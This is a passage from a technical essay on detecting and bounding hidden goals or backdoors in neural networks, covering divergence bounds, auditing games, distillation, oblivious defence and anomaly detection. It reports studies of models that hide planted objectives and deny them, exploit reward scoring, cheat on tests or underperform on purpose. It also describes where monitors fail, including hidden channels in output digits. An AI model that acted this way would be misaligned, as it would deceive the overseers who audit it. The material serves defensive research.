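The expression is the gap between the curve A and its tangent at θ + δ. By Taylor's theorem, the gap equals half of δ² times the second derivative of A at some point between θ and θ + δ. The first derivative of A is the probability p of "yes", and the second is p(1 − p), which is never more than 1/4. Therefore

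KL ≤ ½ × δ² × ¼ = δ²/8.

A shift of 0.1 gives at most 0.1²/8 = 0.00125 nats. A patch that raises an honest probability of 0.5 to 0.525 comes very close to this limit.

The divergence of a whole sequence is the sum of the average divergences of its answers, each given everything that happened before it. The limit therefore holds even if the patch adapts to its earlier answers and to people's reactions. Those reactions add nothing to the sum, as long as the patch can influence people only through its answers. After 1,000 answers, the total is at most 1,000 × 0.00125 = 1.25 nats.

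The same total limits how much the answers can change the probability of any event in the world, because later processing can't increase a KL divergence. Making a one-in-a-million event nearly certain takes about 13.8 nats, so 1,000 answers are far too few. The table shows how quickly the protection weakens as the permitted shift grows.

| Largest shift in log-odds | Most nats per answer | Answers needed to make a one-in-a-million event nearly certain |
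|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00125 | At least 11,000 |
| 0.4 | 0.02 | At least 690 |
| 1 | 0.125 | At least 110 |

This mathematics is well established in differential privacy, which studies how much an algorithm's outputs can reveal about one person's data. Researchers in that field compare the outputs with and without that person's record, rather than with and without a patch. *Optimal Differential Privacy Composition for Exponential Mechanisms and the Cost of Adaptivity* (2019) derives the exact worst case for a single yes/no answer. For a shift of 0.1, the exact value matches 0.00125 to three significant figures.

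KL divergence alone gives a loose limit for events that remain fairly unlikely. By that measure, 1.25 nats could raise a one-in-a-million event to a probability of almost 12 per cent. The Rényi divergence does better because it gives extra weight to outcomes that the patch makes much more likely. A number α > 1 sets the amount of extra weight. *A Better Privacy Analysis of the Exponential Mechanism* proves a result that caps the Rényi divergence of each answer at 0.00125α, and Harrison and Manurangsi (2025), in *Exact zCDP Characterizations for Fundamental Differentially Private Mechanisms*, sharpen it for larger shifts. Over 1,000 answers the cap is 1.25α. With the most favourable choice of α, an event of probability p without the patch can rise to at most

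exp(−(√ln(1/p) − √1.25)²).

For p = 10⁻⁶, the limit is about 0.0012. Suppose the honest probability of "yes" is 0.5 on each of 1,000 unrelated questions. The chance of 576 or more "yes" answers is then about one in a million. A patch that adds 0.1 to the log-odds of "yes" on every question raises that chance to about 0.0007, which is within the limit.

The bound gives much less protection against common events. The same 1.25 nats could raise an event's probability from 10 per cent to as much as 77 per cent, so the method is useful only if the feared outcome is very unlikely without the patch.

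The figures also depend on sampling, but the pump network reports its probability directly. A patch with a limit of 0.1 can move an undistorted report of 0.73 to anywhere between about 0.71 and 0.75. If the network prints six decimal places, the patch can produce any of about 40,000 values, enough to convey about 15 bits in a single answer. Two such answers could convey more than 20 bits, the information in a one-in-a-million event. A program that takes the report as input might use the last digits even if a person ignored them.

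Developers should therefore round the reports to one decimal place. Every value between 0.71 and 0.75 then becomes 0.7, which closes the hidden channel. But a patch can still change the rounded value near a boundary. If the correct value is 0.74, a patch that can shift it by up to 0.1 can raise it to 0.76, which rounds to 0.8 and exceeds the factory's shutdown threshold of 0.75, so the patch alone can decide the outcome.

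Developers also have to establish the limit of 0.1. This is easy if the patch adds a bounded amount directly to the final log-odds, but much harder if later layers process the patch's output, because they might amplify it.

### What a clean test record establishes

Random testing can put an upper bound on a network's failure rate, whatever its weights look like. If the network fails on a share f of all inputs, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent random tests is (1 − f)^n, or roughly e^(−fn). This falls to 5 per cent when fn is about 3. After n tests without a failure, investigators can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

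A thousand tests without a failure put an upper limit of 0.3 per cent on the failure rate, and lowering that limit to one in a million takes three million such tests. Even then, a network that fails slightly less often than the limit could produce almost 1,000 failures in a billion answers. Investigators must also be able to recognize a failure, and they may not notice that a report of 0.80 is wrong unless they know that the honest value is 0.73.

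The rule covers only the distribution the tests came from. If every input is at most ten times as common in use as in testing, the limit rises to 30/n. If some inputs never occur in testing, there is no limit for them. For example, if all the test records date from before a factory opened, a patch that responds to that factory's code could distort every report the factory receives. Three million clean tests wouldn't make this less likely.

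### Proofs that assume the worst

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tested. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to derive such proofs from explanations of how networks work. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest, with an average accuracy of 99.92 per cent. The researchers found that the head attends about 3.4 times as much to a number as to the next smaller one, then copies whatever it attends to.

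The simplest way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million, but this quickly becomes impossible as inputs get longer. A compact proof uses the explanation to check far fewer cases, for instance by treating the attention scores, the copying and the direct route around the attention head separately. It also has to account for the parts the explanation leaves out. The faithfulness test replaces these parts with averages, but the proof has to assume they take the values that would reduce accuracy the most.

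| Proof strategy | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check the three pathways separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use the explanation more fully, with methods to reduce worst-case errors | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without one of those methods | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Approximate the direct pathway, with only a basic error bound | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

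Checking the pathways separately takes about four million times less computation than running every input and still gives a useful guarantee. The last proof is valid but practically useless, since a network that guessed at random would be right more than 1 per cent of the time. The direct pathway contributes almost nothing to the network's actual output, but we can't use this in the proof without checking it.

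Worst-case errors also accumulate. In the earlier example, 100 patches that each add or subtract 0.05 at random typically shift the log-odds by a total of about 0.5. A proof that can't show how the patches are related has to allow for a total of 5. Starting from an honest 0.73, it could guarantee only that the report is between about 0.02 and 0.998. Gross and colleagues had the same problem when they approximated four of the network's matrices separately. The individual errors were small, but their worst-case combination was orders of magnitude larger than the actual result, which made the bound trivial. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in real networks.

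Even a good compact proof may not exclude a harmful patch, because the published proofs concern average accuracy. A guarantee of 95.3 per cent accuracy leaves 4.7 per cent of inputs on which the network could do anything. The method also needs a formal definition of the right answer, which is simple to write for finding the largest of four numbers but not for estimating the probability that a patient has pneumonia.

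Later work has used the method to judge explanations as well as networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a program that takes a network's weights and a proposed explanation and returns a worst-case limit on performance. A more accurate explanation should give a tighter limit, and a simpler one should give a shorter proof. Accumulating errors remain an obstacle, and Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of the typical case. Deep learning theory seems to be moving in a similar direction. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), Simon, Kunin and colleagues find that the most promising research emphasizes accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds.

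### Estimates from the structure of the network

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, now concentrates on such estimates. It calls them mechanistic estimates, and used to call them heuristic explanations. Making a mechanistic estimate means deducing a quantity, such as a network's accuracy, from the network's structure instead of inferring it from sampled runs. Unlike a proof, a mechanistic estimate may treat errors as unrelated when there is no known connection between them. For the 100 patches, the estimated total would be about 0.5 in either direction, rather than 5.

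One purpose is low-probability estimation, which *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) defines as estimating how often a model's output has a given property when the inputs come from a known distribution. With n samples, sampling works if the probability is well above 1/n. If it is far below 1/n, the samples almost always contain no output with the property, so sampling can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

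ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates how knowledge of the mechanism could help. Suppose a catastrophe occurs only if three independent conditions hold, each with probability one in a million. Estimating the joint probability of 10⁻¹⁸ directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Investigators who understand the mechanism could instead estimate each condition's probability from about three million samples and multiply the results. But multiplying them this way requires the conditions to be independent. If a patch caused all three to occur together, the true probability could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

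Results on language models are still modest. The talk *Low probability estimation* reports that methods using a model's internals beat ordinary sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies how often a particular token gets the highest score, for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. Its method breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps. For example, an event with a probability of 10⁻⁸ might be split into eight score levels, each reached by one in ten of the inputs that reached the previous level. A few thousand runs could then be enough if the method can find representative inputs at every level. If a trigger had no intermediate levels, such as an exact code, the search would have no intermediate scores to guide it.

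It isn't obvious how to judge such estimates. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out that a guess of zero has a tiny squared error if the event is rare enough. If the true probability is 10⁻⁸, the squared error is only 10⁻¹⁶, but the guess is useless for deciding whether to deploy a network a billion times. The 2026 study therefore introduces a scoring rule for probabilities that span many orders of magnitude.

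ARC also tests whether anyone can explain a whole network well enough to estimate its accuracy. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, shows how hard this is. Many of the networks have to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. With two numbers, this means finding the smaller one, and a network with 10 weights does it almost perfectly. ARC divided the inputs into wedge-shaped regions where the network's output is linear. In most of the regions, the network can't make a mistake. In the other two, it weights both numbers equally to within about one part in 2¹¹, so it errs only if they are very close together. From the geometry, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs to produce an equally good estimate.

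ARC decides whether such an explanation is complete by adding up its surprise in bits, counting both the coincidences checked in the explanation and any left unexplained. For the network with 10 weights, the signs and sizes of the weights contribute 14 bits, comparisons in four regions contribute 4, and the two near-equalities contribute 22. The total of 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimization used to select the network, so ARC considers the network fully understood.

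ARC has more or less managed this for a network with 32 weights, which is 98.5 per cent accurate. It hasn't managed it for a network with 432 weights and 16 neurons, which finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3 per cent accuracy. The researchers identified what five of the neurons do. One of them roughly tracks the largest number before the latest one. Most of the other 11 have dense connections that the researchers couldn't disentangle. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does.

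Such a breakthrough would still not expose a rare patch, because it hardly changes a network's accuracy. Investigators would instead have to specify the harmful behaviour and then estimate its probability.

Networks with random weights are easier. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (MLPs are plain feed-forward networks) tracks an approximate probability distribution from layer to layer without running the network on any input. For example, if a neuron's input follows the standard bell curve and the neuron replaces negative values with zero, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. In wide networks, ARC's estimates were significantly more accurate than random sampling with the same amount of computation. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports methods that compete with sampling on several other random problems, including counting the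 solutions of logical formulas.

Trained networks are different because training can create the kinds of connection that a simple estimate ignores. ARC is working on extending its methods to them, and eventually hopes to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train the model until that estimate is acceptably small. The estimator would have to stay accurate during this training, since training could otherwise lower the estimate by exploiting the estimator's errors without making the model safer.

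### Measuring goal-directedness

The other methods limit what a component could do or how often it goes wrong, whether or not it has a goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how well a goal explains a system's behaviour. Their measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG), starts with a candidate goal, expressed as a utility function that scores outcomes. For a single decision, it predicts that the system will choose option d with a probability proportional to

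exp(β × expected utility of d).

The number β represents how strongly the system pursues the goal. At β = 0 all options are equally likely, and as β grows the best option becomes nearly certain. MEG uses whichever β best predicts the actual behaviour:

MEG = average of ln(predicted probability of the choice) − ln(1 / number of options).

In one example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction of its choice has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing. MEG is therefore 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options. A mouse that always goes away from it gets the same score, because reliable avoidance is also unlikely to be an accident. If the choice can't affect the outcome, the score is zero.

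MEG can distinguish a fixed correction from a goal in the pump network, but only if the tests include factories where the two would produce different reports. Suppose the network can report either 0.73 or 0.80. At half of the factories, only the higher report leads to a shutdown. At the other half, only the lower report does, because a high report brings a repair crew that can fix a running pump. With shutdown as the candidate goal, a patch that always gets the pump shut down scores 0.69. A correction that always produces 0.80 causes a shutdown at only half of the factories and scores zero. But if investigators looked only at factories where the higher report leads to a shutdown, the correction would also score 0.69.

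The choice of candidate goal matters just as much. Investigators who tested only whether the reports served to increase the factory's output might miss a patch that aimed at something else. Including every possible goal wouldn't solve this. As MacDermott and colleagues point out, any system that always makes the same choice in the same situation gets the maximum score if the candidate goals can be about its own outputs, since one such goal is to produce exactly those outputs. A high score for goals about the numbers an inference network reports would therefore not show that the network is goal-directed.

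A theorem in the paper makes the search for candidates somewhat easier. If the network's reports can affect a later outcome only through some intermediate variables, the network is at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the later outcome. For example, if the reports affect next year's profits only through shutdowns, a test for goal-directedness towards shutdowns would also detect a network that steered towards profits. Investigators could then focus on the reports' immediate effects instead of imagining every distant goal, but only if they know all the routes by which the reports can influence the world.

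When the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues search a large set of utility functions, such as all those a small neural network can represent. The search may miss the best one, so the score is only a lower limit on goal-directedness. A low score therefore doesn't rule out a goal, though a high score is evidence of one. The method also requires running different policies in the environment. The experiments so far used only a small grid world, where the score fell towards zero as the researchers made an agent's moves more random.

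MEG can also miss a patch that rarely activates, because it averages over typical situations. Suppose a patch pursues a shutdown on one record in a thousand, while on the rest the reports lead to a shutdown half of the time by chance. With shutdown as the candidate goal, MEG is about 0.0000005 nats. If the candidate goal is instead a shutdown at the one factory whose code activates the patch, MEG rises to about 0.0007 nats, more than a thousand times higher. But investigators may have no reason to include that factory's code in a candidate goal.

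## Can the patches be removed or tested instead of explained?

Even if there is a limit on what the patches could achieve, they remain in the network. If investigators have recovered the core as an explicit algorithm, developers could write that algorithm as ordinary code and use it instead of the network. Auditors can read code, so a goal hidden in the weights would no longer matter, as long as the program's probabilities come from a source the auditors trust.

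### Running the core without the patches

The program can replace the network without losing accuracy only if it predicts as well. If it predicts worse, the patches were doing useful work, which developers lose by removing them. Subtraction is an easy case because a pocket calculator is more accurate than all the language models that Nikankin and colleagues studied. But developers train large inference networks for tasks that nobody knows how to program, where the loss could be serious. Even for adding two numbers below 100, Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix formula lost about a quarter of the performance.

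Deleting patches one at a time can show whether each one makes the network more accurate. One example is the patch that adds 0.4 to the log-odds of a worn bearing at one factory. If the factory's sensors really are unusually good, and 80 per cent of its vibrating pumps have worn bearings, deleting the patch raises the average log loss on those pumps' records by about 0.014. If the true share is 73 per cent, deleting it removes the extra loss of about 0.015 calculated earlier. About 500 of these records, with inspections of the bearings, would usually be enough to tell the two cases apart. Either effect would be hard to see in the average loss over all records.

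An accurate patch may still have a goal. In the earlier bank example, forecasts of 5 and 90 per cent both come true, so a patch that chose between them in order to ruin the bank would pass this test. Deleting patches that seem useless on average is also risky, since some may handle rare emergencies that the test records don't include.

As a compromise, developers could run both the core and the network, and limit how far the network can move the core's answer. With a limit of 0.1 in log-odds, for example, the previous section's bounds on small shifts would apply whatever the patches do, and nobody would need to analyze the weights. But the limit would also reduce a sound correction of 0.4 to 0.1.

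### Retraining on the network's answers

Developers can also use distillation, which means training a new network on the old one's answers. If a patch is inactive on every query they use, the new network has no examples of the patch's behavior to copy.

Unfortunately, students can learn more than the answers seem to contain. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes the usual experiment on this effect. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls, ask it to continue sequences of numbers, and discard any output that refers to owls. They then take the same original model the teacher was made from and train it on the remaining numbers to produce a student. For comparison, they train another student on numbers from a teacher without the instruction. Sometimes the first student starts to name owls as its favourite animal.

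A student that starts from random weights should be safer. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), subliminal learning is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model, although it can cross between models if the queries cover a broad range of topics. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on low-rank adapters. In their experiments, it was usually strongest for adapters of intermediate rank and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on context. In one case, a student named wolves in 50 per cent of its answers when the test used the same introductory instructions as the training, but in only 13 per cent when it used none, compared with 9 per cent before training. These students learned only from numbers, so the results may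 not hold for broader training.

Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, used a broader mix of general chat and olympiad mathematics. Their teacher was a Qwen model instructed to prefer a particular animal, and their student was a Llama model trained with low-rank adapters. They removed every answer that mentioned the animal or related words. The student became better at mathematics but also named the animal 34 per cent of the time, so the preference had passed from one model family to another. The researchers then tried to keep the improvement in mathematics while removing the preference.

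| Change to the training | Names the animal | Accuracy in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 77% |
| Student rewords the questions | 22% | 78% |
| Student rewords the answers section by section | 11% | 73% |
| Student rewords each answer as a whole | 5% | 53% |
| 1,000 examples repeated 16 times, instead of 16,000 used once | 2% | About the same as with no change |

Repetition may work because the student memorizes particular wordings instead of absorbing the teacher's general tendencies. Prasanna and colleagues aren't sure of this, or whether the method would work for anything more complicated than liking an animal. Telling the student during training that it loved the animal also helped, by making training less likely to build the preference into the student itself. But this worked well only if the instruction named the trait precisely, which developers can't do for a goal they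 don't know about.

Retraining can also expose a trait. In one experiment, the teachers were 14 models from *AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues. Each had a secret habit, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and had been further trained to deny it. When researchers pressed the teachers to describe their hidden behaviour, 22 per cent of the answers revealed it. For students trained on the teachers' replies to ordinary chat questions, the figure was 65 per cent at the point in training when they revealed the habit most often. Removing the replies that displayed the habit made no significant difference. The students seem to have learned about the habit faster than they learned to hide it, and for some habits the figure rose and then fell during training.

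This worked much less well in other conditions. The rate was 18 per cent for a smaller student that didn't share the teacher's original weights, and 7 per cent for students whose teachers had stricter training against confessing.

For an inference network, these results favour a student that starts from random weights and learns from a limited set of queries. However, the student would normally train on the teacher's probabilities. In preliminary experiments, Prasanna and colleagues found that training on a teacher's word probabilities passed on more of a hidden habit than training on its chosen words. It's also unclear how to audit the student. An auditor can't ask a pump network about hidden goals, because it outputs only probabilities about pumps. An auditor could ask a more general predictor for the probability that it has a hidden goal, but these experiments don't show whether its student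 would give a more honest answer.

### Repairing answers without finding the backdoor

Cryptographers have found a way to repair a suspect network's answers without changing the network. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that this can work even against undetectable backdoors. They compare it to handwashing, which removes germs without anyone having to see them.

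This method answers one query by asking several random ones. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100, so that only the last two digits count, and gets a random 15 per cent of questions wrong. Someone wants to know 26 + 38 but doesn't trust the program on that question. They pick a random number, say 51, and ask the program three other questions.

1. 26 + 51 gives 77.
2. 38 − 51 gives 87, because −13 and 87 are the same modulo 100.
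3. 77 + 87 gives 64.

The random number cancels out. The three answers are all right at least about 55 per cent of the time. After many repetitions with new random numbers, the most common result is therefore almost certainly 64, even if nobody knows which questions the program gets wrong.

An attacker could defeat this simple version by corrupting every question that contains 26. To prevent this, the defender needs queries that each look random alone but together determine the answer. Suppose the correct log-odds that a bearing is worn rise in a straight line with a temperature reading from 0 to 10, and a backdoor distorts the network's answers for readings near 4. The defender asks about random readings instead, such as 7 and 9. If the network answers 1.7 and 2.1, the log-odds rise by 0.2 per unit, so the value at 4 must be 1.7 − 3 × 0.2 = 1.1. Taking the median over many such pairs keeps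 occasional bad answers from affecting the result. When a record contains several kinds of reading, the defender picks two points on a line through that record, chosen so that each point alone is uniformly random. Asking about similar records would be less safe, because an attacker could corrupt every record near the original.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this works if the correct answers are close to a linear function or a polynomial of low degree. They have another method for functions of yes/no inputs that are weighted sums of a limited number of patterns, each with a fairly large weight. A pattern is whether an even number of certain inputs are "yes". This class includes shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs. Any sufficiently accurate network must give weight to the same patterns, so the defender can use the network to find them, then re-estimate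 their weights from trustworthy data. This makes the repaired function practically independent of the attacker's choices.

The network only has to be accurate on most inputs, which the defender can check by sampling. The attacker may even choose the record, whereas the trigger is random in the defence game of Christiano and colleagues. But the task has to be of the right type, with uniformly distributed inputs.

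The method also magnifies small errors. For a linear function of n readings, it can guarantee that every answer is within δ of the right value only if the network is within δ/(20n) on most inputs. With 100 readings, guaranteeing the log-odds to within 0.1 would require a network that is within 0.00005 on most inputs. For polynomials of degree d, the magnification grows roughly as (nd²)^d, which is 160,000 for 100 readings and degree 2, before counting constant factors.

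The simplest inference tasks nearly have the right structure. If pieces of evidence are independent given the state of the bearing, their contributions to the log-odds add up, like the 0.98 for vibration and the 1.10 for heat, so the correct log-odds are a linear function of the evidence. But in most factor graphs, messages pass through other hidden variables, and the contributions no longer simply add up. The inputs are not uniform either. With the pump's numbers, 27 per cent of pumps both vibrate and run hot, compared with 22 per cent if the two were unrelated. For statements in ordinary language, it is unclear what a line between two queries would be. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether broader types of function that are common in real data would allow this kind of repair.

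The laws of probability also connect different queries. For instance, a network's answers should satisfy

P(worn | vibrates) = P(vibrates | worn) × P(worn) / P(vibrates) = 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.55 = 0.73.

A patch that raised only the direct answer to 0.80 would violate this equation. But all four queries concern the same pump, so a patch could distort them together. Random queries avoid this problem because an attacker can't tell from any one of them which record the defender cares about.

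Like the relearning defence described earlier, this kind of repair doesn't separate goals from useful exceptions, so it would also remove a sound correction for one factory's sensors.

### How often do investigators find a planted objective?

If the patches have to stay, investigators can at least measure their own ability to find hidden goals. In an auditing game, researchers train a known objective into a model and others try to discover it. Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game in 2025. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), they gave a model 52 false beliefs about the programs that score answers during training, such as that these programs prefer recipes with chocolate even where it doesn't belong. They then trained the model to hide this. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four human teams discovered that the model was trying to exploit the scoring. In another game that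 year, inputs and outputs alone were not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

A team can't play the same game again once it knows the answer, so AuditBench uses an AI agent as the investigator. Its 56 models cover 14 hidden behaviours. Some models learned their behaviour from example conversations, others from invented documents that described it. All of them were then trained not to confess, in one of two ways. The agent investigates a model, makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeds if any guess is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

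| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many replies whose first words the tool supplies | 51.6% |
| Changing the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a second model to write many different prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same techniques were no better than ordinary chat. Tools that examine the model's internals helped mainly with the models that were easiest to audit. For instance, sparse autoencoders raised the number of successful runs from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16 on a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation. On another model, which cheated on programming tests, the autoencoders found features about competitive programming, but the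 agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

The type of training made a large difference. Average success over all tools was 51 per cent for models that learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing, but 22 per cent for models that learned from conversations and had the stricter training.

Suppose an investigator initially thinks a network has a 10 per cent chance of hiding a goal. If an audit that detects 58 per cent of hidden goals finds nothing, the chance falls to 0.042/0.942, or 4.5 per cent. With a detection rate of 22 per cent, it falls only to 8 per cent. These figures assume that the audit never raises false alarms. AuditBench didn't measure the false-alarm rate, because every model in it had something to find and the agent always had to make guesses.

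Later tools have produced more specific clues. *Diff Mining* compares a model's word probabilities before and after fine-tuning. On the model from the 2025 game, it picked out words such as "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that appears in another of the false beliefs. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports a test with three planted objectives, one of them to promote an invented dessert. The method compares a model's internal features with those of reference models, and it found features whose strongest examples named the dessert. But the researchers analysed transcripts in which the model was already promoting the dessert.

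Hidden triggers are harder to find. Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred models with backdoors and could easily tell that something about them was odd. But their best method recovered the trigger only 42 per cent of the time, and two other methods never recovered it, even though the investigators knew what the backdoor was for. Hughes and colleagues think investigators need to know this, because ordinary models also change their behaviour in response to countless phrases, such as a request to answer in Spanish.

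A goal that arose unplanned would probably be harder to find than a planted one. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that their models were fine-tuned narrowly for a single behaviour, which changes a small and fairly interpretable part of a model. *Diff Mining* also needs the original model, which a network trained from scratch doesn't have. Making a model continue plain text worked especially well on models trained on documents about their own behaviour, which ordinary training wouldn't supply. But an unplanned goal might come without any training to conceal it, which would make it easier to find.

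These success rates also don't transfer directly to inference networks. The most successful tools rely on making a model write text, which a network that only outputs probabilities can't do. Tools that examine a model's internals would still apply, but they were less successful.

### Flagging answers that came about in an unusual way

Another approach, called mechanistic anomaly detection, is to check whether a network used its normal mechanisms to produce a given answer. Researchers can do this without describing the mechanisms, but they need a way to tell them apart. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that methods such as sparse autoencoders show which features are active, not which mechanisms are.

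Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly if the prompt contained one of 16 names and to use a faulty rule if it contained one of 16 others. Anomaly detectors learned what normal activations look like from easy questions with correct answers, then had to flag use of the faulty rule on hard questions with new names. They were scored by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a higher anomaly score to a random abnormal case than to a random normal one, so guessing scores 0.5. One of the best detectors averaged 0.94 on a Mistral model but only 0.79 on a Llama model. On tasks other than arithmetic, average scores for the Llama model were below 0.8, and many were close to chance. No detector worked for every model and task. Detection had usually been easier with only one name for each kind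 of answer, probably because the detectors could pick up on the name itself.

An attacker can also train a model to keep its activations looking normal. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid this weakness by repeatedly making small changes to the weights and recording how well the model still supports its original answer. They do the same for a set of trusted examples. If an answer depends on the same mechanisms as the trusted ones, these changes should affect them together, whereas an answer that depends on a separate mechanism should vary more independently.

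On language models with planted backdoors, this method had an AUROC of at least 0.98. In one test, where the trigger was a biography implying that the user was a software engineer, it scored 0.98, while detectors based on activations scored between 0.45 and 0.76. It was much weaker on image models with rare triggers. Keenan and colleagues rated defences on a scale where 0.5 means that a defence achieves nothing. Their best method for checking images one at a time averaged 0.93 when 5 per cent of the training images carried the trigger, but 0.63 when only 0.1 per cent did.

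They attribute the method's success to backdoors having to use the same flat directions in the weights that worry Bengio and colleagues, so the method may target the right directions. But the backdoors in the language models replaced the whole answer with a fixed insult. A single neuron that adds 0.4 to the core's log-odds leaves most of the calculation unchanged, so the answer might still vary together with the trusted ones. The method also needs examples where developers trust how the network produced its answer, not just that the answer is correct. If a goal-directed patch was active on those examples, the detector would treat it as normal.

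Rare patches are also hard to detect without many false alarms. Suppose a patch distorts one record in a million and a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of normal records. The detector would flag about 10,000 normal records for every distorted one it could catch. Nobody could investigate them all, but if the core is available as ordinary code, developers could automatically report the core's answer for every flagged record. The only loss from a false alarm would then be any accuracy the patches would have added.
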